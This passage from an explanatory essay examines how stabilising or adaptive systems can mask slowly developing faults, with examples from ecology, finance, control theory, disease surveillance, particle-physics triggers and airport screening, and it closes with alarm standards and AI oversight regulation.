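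Suppressing variation also removes information. Ecosystems often fluctuate more widely and more slowly as they approach a threshold, but Carpenter and colleagues note that this warning is no longer useful if managers control the variation. The measurements that would otherwise reveal an ecosystem's growing fragility can therefore look increasingly steady. Managers also lose the chance to learn how the ecosystem behaves under different conditions.

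One of the real cases cited, the Goulburn–Broken region of Australia, has the same pattern. Irrigated farming there became well adapted to the usual changes in weather and in prices for its high-value crops. But the standardised system also made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a critical threshold.

The modelling evidence is limited. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited family of models, all of which had a built-in threshold. *Should I stay or should I go?* also relies on a model, in which hunter-gatherers who move between habitats to even out their food intake face a similar trade-off between steady supply and safety. In a news item from the Nelson Institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Carpenter makes a broader claim: "When we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse." Three models with built-in thresholds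 do not establish that this is true of complex systems in general.

### The volatility paradox in finance

In finance, calm can make a system fragile by changing how much risk people take. Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, call one version of this the volatility paradox. In their model, risk generated within the financial system persists during crises even when outside shocks are very small.

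In the model, experts use capital more productively than households do. Experts borrow from households to buy capital, and their own wealth absorbs any losses. When outside shocks are small, experts pay out more of their profits and rely more on borrowing. An investor with €100 of assets can survive a 20% fall in their value if €80 of that is borrowed, but only a 5% fall if €95 is.

If losses use up too much of this buffer, experts must sell capital to households, who will pay less for it. The lower price reduces the value of the capital experts still hold, which forces further sales. The table shows what happens in the model as outside risk falls. A crisis here means any period in which households hold some of the capital, and the time to reach one is in the model's own units.

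| Outside risk | Share of time in crisis | Average time from normal conditions to a crisis | Highest risk generated inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.16% | 24.2 | 6.64% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 31.8 | 6.69% |
| 1% | 3.35% | 26.4 | 6.51% |
| 0.2% | 3.12% | 9.4 | 6.36% |
| 0.1% | 3.14% | 3.1 | 6.33% |

Reducing outside risk from 10% to 1% cuts the time spent in crisis by about three quarters. Below 1%, the time in crisis hardly changes, but the economy moves from normal conditions to a crisis much sooner. The highest internal risk stays almost constant even when outside risk falls by a factor of 100. Calm therefore provides less protection than people might expect, though these figures don't show that a calm economy spends more time in crisis than a turbulent one.

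Brunnermeier and Sannikov state that the mechanism affects the wider economy only if experts cannot insure themselves against at least some economy-wide risks. Experts must also be free to run down their buffers in good times, so the model supports rules that encourage financial institutions to build up capital before a crisis.

The paper's historical evidence is brief. Brunnermeier and Sannikov note that the financial crisis of the late 2000s followed the Great Moderation, a long period of low economic volatility. That sequence is consistent with the model, but a single episode can't rule out other explanations. Outside risk is also an input to the model, so the paper does not test any particular policy for reducing volatility.

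A thermostat that offsets a growing leak also runs out of reserve capacity, but in that case the leak uses it up. In the financial model, people reduce the reserve themselves because conditions are calm.

### What Bode's integral proves

Carpenter and colleagues compare their results to a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode. It concerns sensitivity, written S, which is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency. A value of 0.1 means that the controller reduces the disturbance to a tenth of its original size, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. If L describes the combined response of the process and the controller, then S = 1/(1 + L). Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the standard result:

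∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

Here ω is the frequency and j is the square root of −1. The theorem assumes that:

- the process and the controller are linear, and their behaviour does not change over time;
- the system is stable with feedback;
- L has at least two more poles than zeros, so its response falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies;
- L has no unstable poles, meaning that neither the process nor the controller would run away without feedback.

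Poles and zeros are the values at which L becomes infinite or zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback weakens disturbances and positive where it strengthens them. If L has no unstable poles, the integral is zero, so weakening disturbances at some frequencies requires strengthening them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. If L has unstable poles, the integral equals π times the sum of their real parts, which is positive, so the total amplification must exceed the total reduction.

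The phosphorus-smoothing rule satisfies a version of the theorem for yearly steps. It multiplies the fastest swings by 0.4 and the slowest by 1.6, and the logarithm of this multiplier averages zero over all frequencies.

Stein (2003) argues that real equipment responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, and that nearly all the amplification must fit below it. Without this limit, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly over an endless range of frequencies that it hardly mattered. Suppose a controller reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size at every frequency up to 1 radian per second. If the available bandwidth is 5 radians per second, the controller must amplify disturbances at the remaining frequencies by an average factor of about 1.8. If the bandwidth is only 2 radians per second, the factor is 10.

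The practical penalty therefore depends on the hardware. Stein used a bandwidth of 40 radians per second for the X-29, an experimental jet that was unstable without automatic control. He did so partly because he expected the jet's structure to start vibrating at about that frequency. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) cites technical reports that put the first structural vibration at about 70 radians per second. In Stein's simplified calculation, replacing 40 with 70 lowers the peak amplification from about 1.7 to 1.4.

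The assumptions matter too. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², where s = jω. L has only one more pole than zeros, and the integral is −π/2, so the total reduction exceeds the total amplification. The controller still amplifies every frequency above 1 radian per second, but by at most about 15%.

Bode's theorem proves that a controller meeting the theorem's assumptions can reduce sensitivity at some frequencies only by increasing it at others, but not that every stabilised system is fragile. A high peak in sensitivity does leave less room for errors in the engineer's model before the loop becomes unstable. But an amplified disturbance causes trouble only if it occurs and is large enough to matter. In a large tank, a thermostat might suppress slow changes in temperature and amplify fluctuations that last a few seconds, but those fluctuations may be tiny.

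The theorem also does not model ecological thresholds or investors who borrow more in calm periods. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear ecosystems, so their results depend on the simulations, not on Bode's proof.

### When stabilisation does no hidden harm

Many stabilised systems accumulate no hidden damage. After a cold night, the tank's heater returns to its usual output and the tank is unchanged. Even after a thousand such nights, nothing has built up the way dead wood or salty groundwater does. A program that resends a request after the network drops a message also causes no growing problem, as long as the service has spare capacity.

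Allowing more variation can also be harmful. A single large swing can push a fish population below the point from which it can recover, and the financial model spends the most time in crisis when outside risk is highest. Steady supplies are also useful because people can plan around them. The case for tolerating variation is strongest where small disturbances clear away something dangerous or give managers information they would otherwise lack.

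Some variation is only measurement noise. The tank's sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Averaging its readings doesn't affect the water, and it can make a fault easier to detect. If the expected temperature stays fixed at 60 °C and the alarm threshold is a difference of 1.5 °C, a leak that cools the water by 0.5 °C pushes only about one reading in 44 past the threshold. The average of the last 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, so the engineer can lower the threshold to 0.3 °C. The average typically crosses this lower threshold after about 16 readings and then stays beyond it. But a 4 °C fall that lasts for one reading moves the average by only 0.16 °C, so the monitor misses a fall it would have caught without averaging.

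## Designs and rules that keep unexplained signals visible

Averaging exposed that small leak only because the expected temperature stayed fixed at 60 °C. A baseline that followed the readings would have absorbed almost all of the 0.5 °C within an hour. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, so a monitor that runs for years has to update its baseline while keeping a record of the original.

### A frozen reference beside the adaptive model

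A frozen reference is a copy of the model of normal behaviour that changes only when a person replaces it. The adaptive model handles everyday changes, while the frozen copy shows how far the process has moved since someone last approved it.

Suppose the readings rise steadily, the adaptive baseline uses α = 0.05, and both monitors raise an alarm at 3 standard deviations. The adaptive residual again levels off at 20 times the rise per step, but the frozen residual keeps growing. Leaving noise aside, the results are:

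| Rise per step, in standard deviations | Largest adaptive residual | Steps until the frozen residual reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 150 |
| 0.002 | 0.04 | 1,500 |

The adaptive monitor raises no alarm in any row. With one reading a minute in the tank, the frozen monitor would raise an alarm after 22 minutes, two and a half hours and 25 hours.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found the same contrast in real data. To three large forecasting models that do not change during use, they added a small program that learned from recent errors and corrected each forecast. They ran each model three times on each of five recordings, including road traffic, weather and electricity use. When they introduced a lasting change, the correction absorbed it within 96 steps. Over 960 steps, a change detector monitoring the corrected forecasts raised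 no alarm in the 45 runs. When the same detector monitored the uncorrected forecasts, it raised an alarm in 28 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change.

In 17 runs, the frozen reference still failed to detect the change within that time. Also, runs that share a recording are not independent, and Han and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

The main drawback of a frozen model is that it also raises alarms for harmless drift, as the uncorrected ship-motor monitor did. One way to limit this is to send the frozen model's result as a low-priority notice that normal conditions have changed, and keep the loud alarm for sudden faults. Someone must then investigate the notice and decide whether to approve a new baseline.

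### Approving a new baseline after a vaccine

England's public health agency faced such a decision after July 2013, when infants began receiving a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea. *Using emergency department syndromic surveillance to investigate the impact of a national vaccination program* cites an estimate that, among children under five with gastroenteritis, the virus had accounted for 27% of calls for medical advice and 45% of hospital admissions. Cases usually peaked in February or March. By February 2014, more than 85% of eligible infants had received both doses.

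The spring peak shrank, but the agency's baseline still included the larger peak. Morbey, Elliot and colleagues (2018) warn in *Updating syndromic surveillance baselines following public health interventions* that this could have hidden a new spring outbreak and made false alarms more likely in other seasons. The hidden outbreak would be a case of blinding, as in the ship motors.

The team tested two revisions. Lowering the expected number of cases by a fixed amount reduced the errors by between less than 1% and 60%, depending on the symptom and the data source. Changing the seasonal pattern reduced them by 4% to 75%. The team's fuller account, *Adapting Syndromic Surveillance Baselines After Public Health Interventions* (2020), reports that without any revision the residuals grew by 42% to 198% after the vaccine was introduced.

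The agency's reason for the revision did not depend on the counts, because it knew when the vaccine had arrived, which illness it prevented and which season it should affect. An automatic baseline would have adapted in the same way if a fault in a data feed had removed the same number of cases.

The study measured how well the revised baselines fitted ordinary activity, not how many outbreaks they detected. It also used nearly three years of data from after the change. An agency that waits to collect that much data needs a temporary baseline. It may also never hear about a less public change, such as new software at a call centre.

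The agency's detection program also uses two thresholds in its daily work. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution episodes across London and Paris in 2014* describes one calculated from the previous two years and another from the previous two weeks. The program keeps the alarms from each threshold separate. According to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, a "historical" alarm means activity is unusual for the time of year, and a "spike" alarm means it has recently increased.

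The agency's successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), makes the same distinction in its public reports. UKHSA's *Remote Health Advice Syndromic Surveillance System Bulletin (England) 2025 Week 48* (2025) listed telephone calls about diarrhoea as "No trend" but "Above baseline". *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) shows that several measures of stomach illness in late August 2026 were stable or falling but still above their baselines. A monitor that used only the last two weeks of data would have shown little unusual in either case.

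### Limiting and reporting the total adaptation

A designer can also let the baseline adapt automatically, but only up to a limit. This is easiest when all the adaptation happens in one place. Tveten and Stakkeland leave their trained temperature model unchanged and add a single correction to its residuals. They chose this design partly to avoid retraining, but it also lets an engineer read the total adaptation in degrees. For the ship whose residuals settled around −7 °C, the correction would be about +7 °C.

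If the correction cannot exceed C and the alarm threshold is h, then, ignoring noise, any lasting deviation of more than C + h from the original baseline raises an alarm, however slowly it developed. With C = 2 °C and h = 1.5 °C, a leak could cool the tank by at most 3.5 °C without raising an alarm.

The correction can also give an earlier warning than individual readings. The tank's adaptive baseline averages many readings, so random sensor error moves it by only about 0.08 °C. If a leak cools the water by 0.6 °C an hour, the baseline moves by 0.5 °C in about 70 minutes, while individual readings take 150 minutes to fall 1.5 °C below the frozen baseline. Similarly, a car's engine computer stores a fault code when the total fuel correction reaches its limit.

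The designer has to know how far a healthy process can move, because a limit that is too tight will produce frequent requests for approval. Approvals that each look reasonable can also add up. If each one lets the baseline move another 2 °C, five allow 10 °C. The approval form should therefore show the change since the equipment was new as well as the change since the last approval.

A report can also include evidence that is too weak for an alarm. Dórea and colleagues run three detectors, each with five thresholds, on each series of veterinary test requests. Every threshold exceeded adds a point, so a series can score between 0 and 15, and an analyst decides which score should trigger an immediate report. On real data, this produced one to three false alarms a year for each of the ten series. The analysts also get a weekly report on every series, even if nothing has triggered an alarm. These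 reports take time to read, and analysts may stop paying attention to them.

### Counting the readings that a filter rejects

A filter that rejects a reading should store it, along with the time, the sensor and the reason. Someone also has to notice when rejections become more common, which was Farman's complaint about the satellite ozone data. The program can check for an increase by comparing the number of rejections with the number expected by chance.

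Suppose 100 sensors each send one reading an hour, and the filter normally rejects 1% of readings, independently of one another. The probability of exactly k rejections in an hour follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = [100! / (k! (100 − k)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The probabilities of 0 to 4 rejections add up to 99.66%, so five or more occur in 0.34% of hours. An alarm set at five would sound by chance about once every 12 days. The table shows how quickly the alarm would respond to a higher rejection rate.

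| Share of readings rejected | Chance of five or more rejections in an hour |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 18% |
| 10% | 98% |

Rejections are rarely independent, because one storm or faulty radio link can cause dozens. The program should therefore also count them by sensor and by place. When satellite readings began to fail over Antarctica, a count for that region would have changed noticeably, though a worldwide total might barely have changed.

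A rejection count can also reveal a badly set filter. The correction program that Han and colleagues tested had a check that limited or skipped extreme errors. It should have acted on 0.1% of clean data, but in the median case it acted on 34%. The count doesn't show whether the filter or the data is wrong, so a person still has to find out.

### Tests that limit the lifetime risk of a false alarm

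With a fixed threshold, a monitor that runs for long enough is almost certain to raise some false alarms. Another kind of test, the conformal test martingale, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe it as a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A simple version for the tank works like this:

1. Give each reading a score for strangeness, such as the size of its residual from a fixed model.
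2. Calculate p, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Start with €1 and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each reading. A strange reading with p = 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair.
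4. Raise an alarm if the money reaches €100.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game that starts with €1 and never goes below zero, the chance of ever reaching €c is at most 1/c. If the gambler stops on reaching €c, the average holding is still €1 because the game is fair. If the chance of reaching €c is q, those successes alone contribute at least qc to the average, so qc cannot exceed 1 and q cannot exceed 1/c. With an alarm at €100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

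*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) states a more general form of the inequality that also covers games unfavourable to the gambler. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that this kind of test can reuse old data at every step without the usual statistical penalty for repeated testing.

If a fault makes every p equal to 0.1, the money grows from €1 to €100 in 14 readings. But the gambler usually loses money in healthy conditions. After 100 healthy readings, the money is typically down to about one cent, so the same fault takes 28 readings to detect. After 1,000 healthy readings, detection takes about 150.

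One remedy is to raise an alarm when the money has grown by a factor of c from any earlier value. This procedure, called CUSUM, guarantees that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c readings, but it no longer limits the lifetime risk of one. With c = 10,000 and one reading a minute, the minimum average wait is about a week.

Vovk and colleagues tested these methods with models that had learned to predict the quality of white wines and then received red ones. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the best combination of model and prediction-error score typically needed 55 red wines to detect the change. The worst typically needed 720, and in at least a quarter of trials it raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines. Detection took 29 red wines with a score that ignored the predictions and measured only how much a wine's properties differed from those of the training wines.

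In some runs, the gambler's money stopped growing because the red wines had become "a new normal". The test ranks each new score against all earlier ones, including those recorded after the change. The evidence of a fault therefore weakens if the fault lasts long enough, as it does with a moving baseline.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the scores is equally likely if nothing has changed. Tank temperatures do not meet this condition, because warm water is usually still warm a minute later.

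Han and colleagues showed that overlapping forecasts can cause far more false alarms than a monitor's guarantee allows. In a simulation with no real change, they set the alarm so that at most 5% of runs, or 3 of 60, should ever raise one. Only 2 or 3 runs did when every forecast used fresh data, but 58 or 59 did when each 96-step forecast shared 95 steps with the one before. On the real recordings, all 180 runs raised an alarm, when the guarantee would have allowed about 9. Testing only every 96th score reduced the share of tests with an alarm from about 65% to 4%, but using so few scores also makes a monitor slower to react.

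Automatic responses to these alarms caused further harm. An alarm made the correction program partly reset itself and learn faster for a while. During one brief disturbance in the weather data, this response made one forecasting model's errors seven to nine times as large as they were without the monitor. The other two models' errors grew so large that the researchers' program stopped the runs. The alarm should therefore go to a person or trigger only a limited response.

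These tests are best at detecting lasting changes, so a single strange reading may hardly affect them. A software package described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore offers both these tests and tests of individual readings.

### Reserved capacity at CERN

A classifier that can abstain is useful only if someone has time to examine the inputs it cannot classify. An organisation can guarantee that time by reserving part of its review capacity for them. For example, a team that reviews 100 alerts a day might reserve five of those reviews for alerts that fit no known category, leaving 95 for familiar ones.

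At CMS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, collisions occur up to 40 million times a second, far too often to store them all. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection at CMS* (2025) explains that the first stage of selection, the Level-1 trigger, has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep each collision, and keeps about 100,000 a second. CMS permanently loses the rest.

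Most Level-1 algorithms look for patterns that physicists have chosen in advance, such as a very energetic particle. Broader selections need high energy thresholds to keep the number of selected collisions manageable, so they can miss new low-energy particles. CMS therefore added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which learn from a random sample of collisions without any description of what to look for.

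The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes how AXOL1TL and CICADA worked in 2024. AXOL1TL received a short list of the particles and energy totals that the trigger had already reconstructed. A neural network compressed this list, and the score measured how far the compressed values were from typical ones. CICADA used a map from an earlier processing stage, showing the energy in 4,032 parts of the detector. Its designers trained an autoencoder to rebuild such maps, then trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Both calculated a score in under a tenth of a microsecond.

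The threshold determines how many collisions each detector selects, so physicists set it to keep that number within a limit. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports tests of AXOL1TL at five thresholds, from very loose to very tight. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that collisions selected only by the anomaly detectors made up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate in 2024, which is fewer than 1,000 a second.

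The two detectors selected more than four billion collisions that year, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. The other algorithms would have kept the remaining four-fifths or more anyway. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both detectors are more likely to select collisions with many particles and high energy, which the ordinary algorithms usually collect too. Even a detector that is not designed to find a particular signal can be more likely to select some kinds of collision than others, because of its training data and design.

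So far, this collection has not led to a discovery. Pairs of muons in the AXOL1TL data show clear signs of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although nobody had programmed the detector to look for them. This suggests that the scores have physical meaning, but the Collaboration stresses that the analysis was not a search for new particles. Vami says such a search is the next step.

In a separate search, CMS applied anomaly detection to collisions stored between 2016 and 2018. It used five methods to select the most unusual 1% of collisions, then searched each selection for a peak that might indicate a new heavy particle. The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, below the 3 that physicists usually treat as a first sign and the 5 they require for a discovery.

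Changes in the collider or the detector can also make the trigger's scores drift, so CMS monitors the scores and periodically retrains the networks. If operators raise the threshold to keep the selection rate constant, a real increase in strange collisions would not change the number kept. It would instead show up as a higher threshold, which corresponds to heater power in the tank.

CMS updated AXOL1TL in 2025. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the new version detects most of the simulated test signals more often than the old one at the same selection rate. The team at ATLAS, another LHC detector, has started more cautiously. Its anomaly trigger, GELATO, was selecting one collision per second at the first stage, compared with a target of 500.

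### Inserted test signals

A monitor that has found nothing may be working well or may have missed everything. Testers can check by inserting known signals. In airport security, threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. If the screener stops the bag, the screen displays a message that the threat was artificial. If not, the program records a miss.

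The inserted pictures may also help screeners stay alert. In a laboratory study that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Artificial threats make targets less rare, but they cause some delay whenever a screener stops a harmless bag because of one.

However, the results apply only to the kinds of threat inserted. Suppose screeners catch 180 of 200 artificial guns, a score of 90%, and also find nine real ones. If the real guns were as easy to find as the artificial ones, about ten passed through the scanner and the screeners missed one. If smugglers hid their guns so well that the screeners found only half, 18 passed through and the screeners missed nine, but the test score would still be 90%.

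X-ray pictures also can't test how well staff search passengers. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to his back.

Software engineers use a similar method called fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which the company described in 2011, switches off working servers at random during office hours, when engineers are available to respond. This shows whether the service survives the loss of a server, but not whether anyone would notice a server that drops 2% of requests. Netflix also built a tool that adds delays. Each tool covers only the faults its designers thought of, and a test can cause a real outage if recovery fails.

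Han and colleagues' experiments show that testing with only one type of fault can make a check look more effective than it is. When they added brief spikes to 5% of the data, the check for extreme errors kept the average error within 5% of its clean level in the runs that finished. But frozen values, like those from a stuck sensor, raised the error to between about 3 and 15 times its clean level on four of the five recordings.

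Another example is the CMS search for new particles. Some heavy particles would produce jets, or narrow sprays of particles, with two distinct cores, and others would produce jets with three. According to Vami, a filter designed for two cores improved the search for an inserted two-core signal but made the search for a three-core signal markedly worse than using no filter. All five anomaly detection methods did better than an unfiltered search for both signals, but not as well as a search designed for the specific signal.

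Testers can reduce the problem by varying the signals. Dórea and colleagues inserted outbreaks of five shapes, four sizes and three durations because they did not know how a real outbreak would appear in laboratory requests. No single detector was best for all of them, so the team combined three. Testers should also mark inserted data and remove it afterwards so it does not become part of the baseline.

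CMS also tested one of its methods on real top quarks, and the method separated them from other jets without any labelled examples. This is stronger evidence than a test on a simulated signal, although physicists already knew that the top quarks were there and roughly what they looked like.

### What standards and laws require

Industrial standards already require records of muted alarms. ISA-18.2, a US standard for process plants, appeared in 2009 and was revised in 2016. The international version, IEC 62682, appeared in 2014, with a second edition in 2022. Both allow operators to shelve an alarm temporarily, engineers to program conditions that suppress it, and maintenance staff to take it out of service.

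Under ISA-18.2, operators must be able to see which alarms are suppressed, and the system must keep a record. Shelving mutes an alarm for a limited time, so a tank alarm that an operator shelved would come back when the time ran out. The standard also recommends a target of zero alarms suppressed outside approved procedures.

Companies adopt these standards voluntarily unless a regulator or a contract requires them. The standards also cover only alarms that a plant has defined. If a filter discards a reading or a baseline comes to include a leak, there is no alarm to suppress, so there is no entry in the record.

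Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, recognise their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and override or stop it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The Act also requires automatic logs, which could preserve evidence of a rejected input or a changed baseline if the provider chooses to record it.

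These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, nobody can say how well the oversight rules work in practice.

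In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can include automatic updates.

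For example, a company might plan to use images from new scanners to retrain a program that detects lung tumours, provided the retrained program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The test set is a frozen reference, and the 95% threshold limits how far performance may fall. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But a fixed test set has the same weakness as any inserted signal, because it contains only the kinds of tumour the company has already collected.
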